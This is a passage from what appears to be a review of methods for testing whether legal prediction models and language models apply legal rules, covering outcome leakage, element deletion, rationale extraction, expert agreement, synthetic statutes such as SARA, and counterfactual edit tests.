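| All | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law predicted the outcomes of the same claims from the same summaries and descriptions, and scored about 51. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leakage when it is available, that 4% of the phrases are enough to beat human experts, and that a model can still find "genuine legal signals" after those phrases are removed.

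The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks. Removing the flagged phrases at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points. An accuracy of about 62% on 1,128 claims has a standard error of about the same size, 1.4 points, although comparing two versions of a model on the same claims is more precise. In the Strasbourg cases, deleting the paragraph numbers lowered the score by 30 points.

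The drop could be small even if there was a lot of leakage, because three-word phrases overlap. For example, "the claimant failed to attend" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to attend". If DeepSeek flagged only the middle phrase, the model could still use the other two. This redundancy also explains how a model can score 56.07 using only 200 phrases, yet lose little when they are removed. The surrounding phrases carry much of the same information, so neither figure measures how much of the original score came from leakage.

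It is also unclear how many of the 200 phrases are leakage. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none). They agreed on whether a phrase was leakage in 73% of cases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's in 67% of cases and the professor's in 53%, which is little better than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

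One flagged phrase that the model associated with winning was "unauthorised deduction from". It comes from the name of a type of claim, unauthorised deduction from wages, and the employee knew the type of claim before the hearing. If these claims succeed more often than others, the phrase predicts a win, but it doesn't show what the tribunal decided in a particular case. Another flagged phrase, "respondents failed to", may report a finding, but it may also be part of the allegation. For instance, a disabled worker who claims that an employer failed to make reasonable adjustments has to prove that failure.

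Watson and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on these phrases. Human annotators marked some claim summaries as revealing the outcome, and all but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception used single words, so it could not capture a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". These results fit the leakage explanation well, although the marked claims may also have been easier for other reasons.

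The comparison with human experts is weak evidence about legal ability. The models were trained on 32,030 labelled claims, which show how often each type of claim succeeds. The experts had no such examples and were expected to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. DeepSeek, which read the same summaries without examples, scored 47. A good part of the trained models' advantage may therefore come from the success rates in their training data.

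The "genuine legal signals" are the least certain of the three conclusions. The retrained model scored 61.62 using whatever remained in the text, which includes relevant facts but also the type of claim, the tribunal's habits of description and any leakage that DeepSeek missed. The Strasbourg model also recovered its score without the paragraph numbers, but its training cases still contained the set sentence about the applicant's lawyer. A label-changing test, for example on the employee's length of service, would better show whether the employment model uses relevant facts.

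### Filtering out irrelevant wording

Both studies began with a list of suspected cues. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, instead tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant wording in general, using Strasbourg cases and clauses from US contracts. They divided the content of a case text, T, into the information that determines the judgment, C, and everything else, N, such as grammar and writing style. In their causal diagram, C leads to the judgment, Y, while C and N together produce T. A model should learn how Y depends on C, but it sees only T, where some features of N may happen to correlate with Y.

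Test cases from the same court and period as the training cases contain the same shortcuts. Chen and colleagues count 25 patterns of dependence that a model could learn from such data. Eleven would fit the training data perfectly, but only one of these makes the judgment depend on C alone.

To separate C from N, they used a program that extracts short statements from sentences, such as "Bob robbed Alice". They then altered the model's attention scores, which control how much the model's reading of one word draws on another. If S is the original score for a pair of words, and A is 1 when the program links the two words and 0 when it doesn't, the new score is:

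S′ = αS + (1 − α)SA

Pairs of linked words keep their full score, while the scores of unlinked pairs are multiplied by a factor α, such as 0.6. This weighting raised LEGAL-BERT's macro-F1 on violated articles from 66.0 to 68.5.

Chen and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the model learned causal knowledge. But the program that identifies C uses grammar, not legal knowledge. "The client wore a white hat" and "the client signed the contract" are both grammatical statements, so the filter would keep the white hat that Holmes's lawyer leaves out. The filter mainly reduces the influence of punctuation and words like "the", which had made up most of LEGAL-BERT's highly weighted tokens.

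The paper also says that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of LEGAL-BERT's judgments, but its results show less than 1% for every type of edit on the same task. Hiding a single word changed 0.34% of LEGAL-BERT's predictions and 0.25% of the altered model's. The robustness measure counts a wrong answer that stays wrong as a success.

### Removing a legal element

A more direct test of rule-following is to delete the facts that the law requires. In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this with Chinese criminal cases from CAIL2018. They used the four-element theory, which they describe as dominant in Chinese criminal trials. Under this theory, a crime requires a subject who can be held responsible, an object that the law protects (such as property), harmful conduct, and a mental state of intent or negligence.

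CAIL2018 has no innocent defendants, so An and colleagues added 462 from prosecutors' decisions not to prosecute. Two law graduates labelled each sentence in 685 other cases with the elements it concerned. For each element, the researchers deleted every sentence about it and checked whether each model still predicted the same charge. The table gives the share of predictions that did not change and each model's accuracy on complete cases.

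| Model | Accuracy on complete cases | Subject deleted | Mental state deleted | Conduct deleted | Object deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 82.4% | 84.4% | 77.7% | 57.2% | 69.3% |
| TopJudge | 82.7% | 77.2% | 66.6% | 57.4% | 64.4% |
| FewShot | 82.9% | 82.6% | 75.3% | 61.9% | 74.0% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 92.0% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 82.6% |
| Lawformer | 91.0% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 84.1% |

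The two most accurate models were also the most likely to predict the same charge, whichever element was missing. Lawformer, a model trained on Chinese legal cases, predicted the same charge in 71.2% of cases after the researchers deleted every sentence labelled as describing what the defendant did.

An and colleagues argue that the models violate the presumption of innocence, because a court must acquit unless the prosecution has proved all four elements. Their argument is convincing for conduct, but less so for the subject. If a summary doesn't mention the defendant's age, most lawyers would assume the defendant was an adult, and would be right in nearly every case that reached a court. A fairer test would state that the defendant was twelve. The models also had few chances to learn when to answer "innocent", since only about half of the 462 innocent cases were available for training.

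An and colleagues also took cases of forcible seizure, such as snatching a bag, and added that the defendant was armed, which makes the crime robbery. BERT wrongly kept the old charge in 14.5% of 200 cases when the added weapon was a knife, but in 88% when it was a baton. The law treats both as weapons, but knives are much more common in the data. BERT had apparently learned to connect knives with robbery without learning the rule about weapons.

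The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal representations which element a sentence concerned. It could, but it generally did slightly better with versions of BERT and Lawformer that had not been trained to predict charges. Training on outcomes had led Lawformer, for instance, to associate "did not pay back the money" with misappropriating company funds. Lawformer made this association even when the failure to repay came after the investigation had begun, which is irrelevant to the charge.

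### Two ways of extracting a model's reasons

In all these experiments, a person decides what to remove. Rationale extraction instead searches the text for the passages on which a prediction depends. Namazov and colleagues tested two such methods on the LEGAL-BERT model they had trained on their new Strasbourg dataset.

The first method, MaRC, searches for a small set of words, preferably adjacent, that is enough to produce the model's prediction and whose removal would undermine it. The second, ISR, scores the words in seven ways, including at random, and for each case keeps the scoring whose selected words change the model's output most when removed.

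One legal expert marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases where the court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second expert then saw only the passages chosen by the first expert and by the two methods, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. The second expert answered no to both questions for the ISR passages in nine of the ten cases, and for the MaRC passages in seven.

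Many of the extracted passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or "000 . 8 . on 28". The human expert had marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which formed a coherent account. The expert's 91 passages totalled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's 168, but Namazov and colleagues describe the expert's passages as far more sufficient.

They conclude that models often predict violations on grounds that lawyers find unsatisfactory. Researchers call an extracted passage faithful if the model's prediction depends on it, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. The expert's verdict concerns plausibility, so it supports the conclusion only if the passages are also faithful.

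| Text given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.77 |
| Only the passages from MaRC | 0.58 |
| Only the passages from ISR | 0.60 |
| Only randomly chosen passages | 0.51 |

By this measure, neither method captured most of what the model was using. On a separate sufficiency score based on the model's confidence, ISR got 0.28, barely above the 0.25 for random passages. The expert's poor opinion of ISR's passages may therefore reflect flaws in ISR more than flaws in the model. MaRC scored 0.61, but it chooses its passages partly for sufficiency.

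The fragments are partly a product of the methods, which select stretches of word pieces without regard to where sentences begin. If the model relied on the sentence "the authorities did not enforce the judgment for six years" and the method returned "enforce the judgment for", a lawyer would reject the fragment even though the model had used a relevant fact. Extending each fragment to the full sentence before showing it to the expert would make the comparison fairer.

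Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to judge in place of the expert. The best of them, Llama 3.1, reached only fair agreement with the expert, and this estimate was very uncertain because it came from 30 sets of passages. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

### How far lawyers agree with one another

Comparing a model with a lawyer makes most sense if another lawyer would have marked the same passages. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two experts in international human rights law. The experts read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases and saw which articles the applicant had invoked. For each of the 76 case-article pairs, they predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction.

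The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree completely. The two experts' average kappa was 0.24, and their highest for any combination was 0.56. An average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. With those numbers, a kappa of 0.24 means that they agreed on about 80% of the words, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked, and that both marked only about 150 words.

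Some of the disagreement arose because Article 6, on fair trials, contains several separate rights, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had relied on. Their average kappa was 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for the other articles. It was 0.09 for complaints that the court's database had left out, which were usually secondary. The experts also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs.

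Xu and colleagues then compared the experts with several BERT models. The models' kappa with either expert was between 0.09 and 0.12, about half the experts' kappa with each other. Giving LEGAL-BERT the text of the article along with the facts raised its macro-F1 from 76.5 to 80.8 but hardly changed its agreement with the experts. Only one of the two measures rose in the earlier Strasbourg result as well, though there it was agreement rather than the score.

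Lawyers seem to agree more when the question is narrower. The table shows agreement in several studies, on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the studies tested written explanations of predicted Indian judgments. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated 100 explanations by four language models. In *NyayaRAG* (2025), experts rated explanations a model wrote with or without statutes and precedents.

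| What the experts did | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the words that supported their prediction | Xu and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Said which legal element a sentence concerned | An and colleagues | 0.64 |
| Said whether a passage from MaRC supported a violation | Namazov and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Said whether a passage from ISR supported a violation | Namazov and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Rated an explanation's clarity, links and usefulness | *Vichara* | 0.63 to 0.70 |
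| Rated explanations based on facts alone or noisy text | *NyayaRAG* | Below 0.35 |

These figures come from different courts and tasks, so their exact order means little. But two lawyers could plausibly agree on whether a sentence concerns intent and still disagree on which 400 words of a long case matter most. The question about intent is also more useful for testing rule-following, because it connects a passage to a condition in the rule.

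Giving the experts more information can also raise agreement. For *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), legal experts marked sentences in the facts that supported or opposed the outcome. The researchers let them read the whole judgment, partly because the same sentence can count for or against a party depending on how the court interpreted it. This probably makes the marks more consistent, but it also means they record the court's interpretation of the facts. A model given only the facts could weigh sentences differently from the experts and still have a sound legal basis for its answer.

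### What a highlighted passage can show

A highlighted passage shows at most which part of the text mattered to a prediction, or to a lawyer. It doesn't show which rule connects that part to the outcome. Suppose a man spent three years in custody awaiting trial, and a lawyer and a model both highlight the sentence that says so. The lawyer may be asking whether three years was reasonable given the complexity of the case, while the model may have learned that long periods in custody usually go with violations.

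Two lawyers may highlight the same sentence for opposite reasons. Xu and colleagues report that their experts agreed more on which passages to highlight when they predicted different outcomes (a kappa of 0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). One sentence in the paper gives the opposite coding for this comparison, which would reverse the result. But the experts' explanation, that they may have picked the same facts and interpreted them differently, fits the result as reported.

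Written explanations avoid this problem because they can state the rule and how it applies. This may partly explain why the advocates in *Vichara* could agree about their quality. But a language model can write a good explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. The explanation also has to persuade a reader, and the standard automatic measures are a poor guide to whether it will. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on them among the four models in *Vichara*, but the advocates preferred GPT-4o-mini.

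Highlights are most informative when they fall on something that no legal rule could make relevant. If a model gives great weight to "represented" or to a paragraph number, researchers can test whether it relies on that cue by deleting or inserting it, as they did with the Strasbourg cases. A highlight on a relevant fact is weaker evidence, because the model may be responding to the wording rather than the fact, as BERT did with the knife.

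A legal claim often fails because a required fact is missing, for example when an employee never shows that her employer knew about her disability. A lawyer would notice the omission, but there is no passage to highlight. A method that explains predictions by selecting words from the text therefore cannot represent that reason, even if the model used it.

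## Experiments in which the correct rule is known

Researchers who write the rule themselves can produce any number of cases in which exactly one required fact is missing. They also know the right answer to each case without relying on a court's decision. A program labels every case by applying the rule, so a model that disagrees with a label has got the rule wrong.

Some of these experiments train a model on decided cases and check whether it has learned the rule behind them. Others give a language model the text of a rule and check whether it can apply it.

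### A welfare benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a neural network could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone. He invented the rule because, in an area of law that nobody fully understands, he would have had nothing to compare the network's reasoning with. The rule concerns a benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

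1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance (50 miles in the later replication) if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

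The sixth condition is odd as social policy but useful as a test, because distance alone does not predict the outcome and a network has to combine it with the type of patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them grants and half refusals. Each case contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. For each condition, the program generated 200 refusals that failed it but filled in the other facts at random, so most refusals failed several conditions at once.

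Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output). They decided 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly. He then varied the age of made-up claimants from 0 to 100 while keeping every other condition satisfied. The networks with one and two hidden layers would have granted the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. The third took some account of age and sex, but its age thresholds were far too low, and those for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

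The networks could score so well because most refusals failed more than one condition. Suppose a network has learned every condition except age and distance. It correctly decides all 1,200 grants and the 800 refusals designed to fail one of the four conditions it has learned. The other 400 refusals were designed to fail age or distance. Bench-Capon assumes that each of the four learned conditions also fails in half of these, so the chance that a case passes all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The network wrongly grants 400 ÷ 16 = 25 claims and scores 2,375 out of 2,400, or about 98.95%. The same reasoning gives the scores for networks that have learned fewer conditions.

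| Conditions the network knows | Refusals it gets right, out of 1,200 | Score on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 98.95% |

### Refusals that fail only one condition

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. Besides the ordinary test, they used one in which every refused claimant failed exactly one condition. They also built separate tests for the age and distance conditions. In each, claimants met the other five conditions, so the outcome depended only on the condition being tested. The table shows the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer.

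| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The first network scored 50% on the distance test, the same as a network that grants every claim. Its 72.39% on the single-failure test is lower than Bench-Capon's explanation implies. A network that ignored only age and distance would have missed 400 of 2,400 cases and scored 83.3%, so this one must also have learned some of the other conditions poorly.

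With 2,400 cases, single-failure training lowered the score on the ordinary test by almost three points and raised the score on the age test by 34 points. Someone who chose between the two networks by their ordinary scores would pick the one that had learned less of the rule. In the original experiment, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the ordinary test after either kind of training, so those scores gave no basis for choosing.

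Adding more ordinary cases helped much less than changing the kind of case. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases could gain almost nothing more on the ordinary test by learning about age or distance. In the replication's data, random facts fail some conditions much more than half the time. For example, only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain at least four payments. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a network that ignored age and distance would still score about 99.8%.

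The networks could learn both the age and distance conditions. Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit that depended only on these, without the irrelevant facts. Networks with two or three hidden layers, trained on ordinary cases, scored at least 98% on every test. In the full version, the other four conditions already accounted for most refusals, although the irrelevant facts may also have made learning harder.

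Bench-Capon considered which kind of training set real claims would resemble. People tend to claim only if they have some chance of qualifying, so refused claims might fail just one or two conditions, and only narrowly. But this assumes that claimants understand the conditions. Someone with only a collection of past decisions can't tell which kind of data they have. The collection may contain no failures for some conditions, as with age and sanity in CAIL2018.

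### Imputability in Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which state when a person must repair damage to someone else. There must be damage, an unlawful act must have caused it, and the act must be imputable to the person, meaning that the person was at fault or is answerable for the act by law or common opinion. If the act was unlawful because it breached a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty must have been to prevent such damage.

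The researchers expressed the rule in ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The rule imposes a duty to repair the damage in 112 of them. Networks trained on all the possible cases learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly, but a lookup table of those cases would also give the right answers. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, scored 98% to 99% on a balanced test.

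Another test used 128 cases in which only imputability could decide the outcome. Imputability was missing in 16 of them, so the correct output for those was 0 (no duty). The network with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875, from which Steging and colleagues conclude that it wrongly found imputability in 87.5% of these cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 91% to 94% accuracy they report for the same test, which would imply errors in roughly 48% to 72% of the cases without imputability. Even at the lower end, the network often predicted a duty for damage that the law does not attribute to the person.

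The overall score could hardly have shown this. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a network that ignored imputability would still score about 99.1% on a balanced test. The network would also have had little chance to learn the role of imputability, because a balanced training set of 500 cases contains only about four in which it decides the outcome.

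From these experiments, Steging and colleagues derive a method with three steps:

1. Measure the model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the law to design test sets that each target one element of the rule.
3. Compare the model's answers on those sets with the answers the rule requires.

They liken the method to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program separately. The results can also show which training cases to add. But the method works only if someone already knows the rule, and a good result on one element is not evidence about untested elements. Inspecting the network's weights is not an easy substitute. When Bench-Capon examined the connection weights of his better network, he found no sign that the claimant's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts.

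### Giving the model the statute

These networks had to infer the rule from decisions. A language model can be given the rule in its prompt, so a lack of informative examples can't explain a wrong answer.

The best-known test of this kind is SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, released in 2020. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 short invented cases. In 276 of the cases, the model answers a yes-or-no question, usually about whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it calculates someone's tax. SARA's creators also translated the statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) reports that the resulting program solves the task perfectly, while the machine-learning models of the time did poorly.

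The correct answer in SARA is the one that follows from the edited statutes, which may differ from the real law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it demonstrated the model on a SARA case. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that the answer, $10,598, was correct under the edited statutes but wrong under the actual tax code. GPT-4 answered 186 of the 276 yes-or-no questions correctly, or 67%.

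Earlier that year, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) had tested GPT-3 on 100 of the yes-or-no questions. Its best score was 71%, and it scored 38% with the same prompt without the statute, so including the text helped. In one mistake, made with a different prompt, GPT-3 correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but then matched her to the paragraph for fathers and mothers instead of the next one, for stepparents.

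Newer models do much better. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-5.1 did best on the tax calculations, getting 82.3% exactly right, while GPT-4o, from 2024, got 10.4%. The calculations are the stronger test because an exact amount is hard to guess. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) found that always answering "$0" was right in 5 of the 100 cases, while GPT-5 was right in 76.

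SARA has been on the internet for years, though, so newer models may have seen its cases and answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from reworded versions. After correcting for guessing and for a preference for certain answer positions, they estimated contamination, the degree to which a model had already seen the dataset, at 90.5% to 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% to 29.0% for GPT-4o. A high score on the original questions is less convincing when a model recognises the cases, even though recognising a case doesn't prove that the model remembers its answer.

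### Statutes made of invented words

Blair-Stanek and colleagues generated statutes from nonsense words so that GPT-3 could not have memorized them. One statute defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) lists two kinds of soultratessly, and subsection (c) lists two kinds of parkinse, one of which is a "portle". If Alexis is a portle, subsection (b) does not apply to her, because only (c) mentions portles, but GPT-3 answered that it did.

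GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on statutes as simple as this one, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better when the researchers rewrote the subsections as numbered sentences, so the legal layout did not cause the errors. In 2,204 of the 2,272 errors in one count, GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. The person in each problem fell under the statute's main term (Alexis, for example, is a rolang through subsection (c)). A model that checked only whether the statute as a whole covered the person would make this kind of error.

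Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes to 100%. On larger statutes, with three options per definition and three levels of definitions, it reached 81%. GPT-3 is obsolete, but the design still works for any model because a program can generate a new statute for every test.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests models on a one-sentence rule: believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe Alice. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, the model should believe that the train is late. In a single chain of witnesses, the answer is "yes" when the number of witnesses is odd and "no" when it is even. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini was right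 about 54% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. The stronger models of early 2025 also made mistakes on the harder puzzles.

A more recent test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses much richer invented rules. Experts wrote long documents containing information that models could not have learned in training, including the complete legal system of a fictional country, with precedents for the model to apply. Without the documents, the one model tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so memory was almost no help. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Many failures occurred because models ignored information in the documents.

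That score can't be read as a measure of legal ability, because the tasks also cover games, product manuals and experimental data. The tasks have an average of 16.6 separate checks each, so they require much more than a single verdict.

### Amended statutes

When a statute is amended so that the correct answer changes, a model that answers from memory will be wrong. To test models on changed rules, Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a language model to change numbers and dates in the SARA statutes and checked the changes by hand. They made the same changes in the Prolog version and used it to compute the new answers. The table compares scores on the original and amended statutes. The yes-or-no columns cover the 100 questions that involve numerical reasoning.

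| Model | Yes or no, original | Yes or no, amended | Exact tax, original | Exact tax, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 84% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 83% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 84% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 81% | 10% | 20% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the original scores and that language models reason unstably about new cases. The yes-or-no results give this some support, since the newer models lost 11 to 15 points while GPT-4o, which recognised less of SARA, lost none. But all twelve models scored between 80% and 85% on the amended yes-or-no questions, even though their scores on the amended tax calculations ranged from 6% to 77%. The yes-or-no questions therefore probably measure something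 besides the ability to apply the statute. If most of the correct answers became "no" after the amendment, for example, a weak model could do well by always answering "no".

The tax calculations are more favourable to the models. GPT-5 calculated the exact tax in 80% of roughly 100 cases under the original statute and in 77% under an amended version that it could not have seen. The drop is smaller than the first score's standard error of about four points. A model that reproduced remembered amounts would have failed wherever the amendment changed the tax. The two scores imply that GPT-5 was right under both versions in 57% to 77% of cases, including any in which the correct amount stayed the same. Claude Opus 4 fell from 49% to 30%, so the result does not hold for every model.

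When the researchers altered the facts as well as the statute, GPT-5's yes-or-no score fell to 73%. That drop is harder to interpret because the wrong amounts in the new questions were within about 5% of the right ones, which made the questions more difficult for reasons unrelated to memory.

A model that applies the statute correctly can still give a wrong amount because of an arithmetic mistake. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also ran a test in which each model only translated the facts of a case into Prolog, and the hand-written program applied the statute. GPT-4o's score on the amended tax calculations then rose from 20% to 80%. It could evidently extract most of the facts, and struggled mainly with applying the rule or doing the arithmetic. The higher score is little evidence that GPT-4o follows rules, though, since the program applied the rule for it. The program also contained the same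 encoding of the statutes that produced the answer key, so it would have reproduced any mistakes in the key.

These amendments changed only numbers and dates, so a model could handle them by following a familiar procedure with the new figures. This would be harder if an amendment removed a condition, added an exception or changed an "and" to an "or". For example, if two requirements for a deduction became alternatives, a model that still applied the old structure would deny the deduction to people who met only one.

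Real amendments also require deciding which version of the law governs a case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models can do this. The applicable version generally depends on when the relevant events happened, so the old law may still govern a dispute that arises after the amendment. There are exceptions, for example when the new law fills a gap or better protects someone's rights. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), which uses Korean law, reports that recent models consistently struggle to recognise changes in the law and reason about their context. A model could fail such a test even if it can apply either version when told which to use.

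### Longer cases under the same rule

Models can also fail when a problem requires many steps, even if they can apply each rule involved. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,765 generated problems about which possessions people can keep when they go bankrupt in the United States. Experts encoded real federal and state statutes, and a program worked out the correct answers. A typical provision protects one kind of property up to a limit, such as $4,450 for a motor vehicle. The hardest task is to choose between the available sets of laws and divide the allowances among a person's possessions so that the person loses as little as possible.

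GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.933 on the basic version of this task and 0.404 on the advanced version, which involves more possessions, more changes of address and the laws of more states. Increasing the number of possessions alone from two to eight lowered its score by only 0.034. Servantez and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the combination of difficulties.

They also isolated the rule that determines which state's law applies, based on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were perfect or nearly so when the person had lived in one place. When the number of homes rose from three to four, every reasoning model's F1 fell by at least 0.145. The rule was the same throughout, so the models probably made more mistakes in applying it, as people who know the rules of long division do with longer numbers.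 To find out whether a model uses a condition, testers should therefore start with short cases and lengthen them later, so that they don't mistake a failure on a long case for ignorance of the condition.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would probably score higher.

### What artificial cases leave out

Generated cases lack much of what makes law difficult. Their facts are complete and undisputed, while a court may have to decide which of two witnesses to believe. The witness puzzles do contain conflicting testimony, but they also supply a rule that settles every conflict, which courts don't have. Vague terms are usually missing too. Servantez and colleagues deliberately left out provisions that protect property only if it is "reasonably necessary", because they wanted objectively correct answers. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal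 tests that includes SARA, notes that real questions about statutes usually don't have strict yes-or-no answers.

Bench-Capon wanted to study "open-textured" law, whose terms have no sharp boundaries, and he acknowledged that his six conditions looked open-textured only to someone who didn't know them. He also ran similar experiments with blurred conditions and reported broadly the same results. But a blurred threshold for capital is still easier to deal with than a term such as "reasonable", whose application may depend on a value judgment.

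The objection limits what a good score can show, because a model that calculates Alice's tax correctly under an amended statute may still be poor at deciding whether an expense was reasonable or whether Alice was telling the truth. A bad score is harder to dismiss, because if a model overlooks a condition when the facts are clear and the rule is provided, there is little reason to expect it to apply that condition reliably in a forty-page judgment.

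The artificial experiments show that a network trained on outcomes can score 99% while ignoring a third of the conditions. Because the researchers chose how the refusals were distributed, the results can't tell us how often this happens with real cases.

Testers could reintroduce some vagueness and still know the correct answer by using cases that fall clearly on one side of a vague term. For example, a bankrupt person's only winter coat should count as "reasonably necessary" and a second yacht should not. If a model protected both, or neither, testers could conclude that it was not applying the term, without having to decide exactly where the term's boundary lies.

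## Tests that change the facts and watch the model's verdict

Testers can also edit realistic criminal cases. This is easier than writing a whole rule and generating cases from it, because they only need to know how one edit affects the legal answer.

### Two edits to one case

Suppose a man swings a metal pipe at a colleague during an argument and fractures his skull. In China this is intentional injury under Article 234 of the Criminal Law. A tester writes two more versions of the case. The first changes only the defendant's sex, so the answer should still be Article 234. In the second, the man was carrying the pipe and hit his colleague when he turned around without looking. That is injury through negligence, so the answer should change to Article 235. The model receives each version separately.

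Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, express this design in two formulas. If f(x) is the model's answer to a case x, and f(τ(x)) is its answer after an edit τ, then:

- Invariance is the share of label-preserving edits for which f(τ(x)) = f(x).
- Change alignment is the share of label-changing edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x).

The second formula counts any change as a success. If the edit to negligence makes the model switch from Article 234 to Article 233, negligently causing death, its change alignment goes up even though the colleague did not die. Change alignment therefore has to be read alongside statute correctness, the share of label-changing edits after which the model names exactly the right statutes. The table shows how three imaginary models would score if they all got the original cases right.

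| Model | Invariance | Change alignment | Statute correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Switches to a wrong article after every edit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If half of the edits should change the verdict and half should not, a model that never changes its answer passes half of the test without using the edited part of any case. That model would score zero on a stricter test that included one edit of each kind for every case and gave credit only when the model handled both correctly.

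### Nine kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues sort edits by the part of legal reasoning they affect.

| What the edit changes | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes outside the law | The defendant's gender or wealth, the level of the court | No |
| Wording | A paraphrase or a different order of events | No |
| Law mentioned in the prompt | A similar statute that does not apply | No |
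| Minor facts | A detail that decides nothing | No |
| Views about the outcome | An irrelevant expert opinion | No |
| Elements of the offence | The amount of money or the severity of the harm | Yes |
| Mental state | Negligence instead of intent | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, surrender to the police | Yes |
| The boundary between similar statutes | Fraud instead of theft | Yes |

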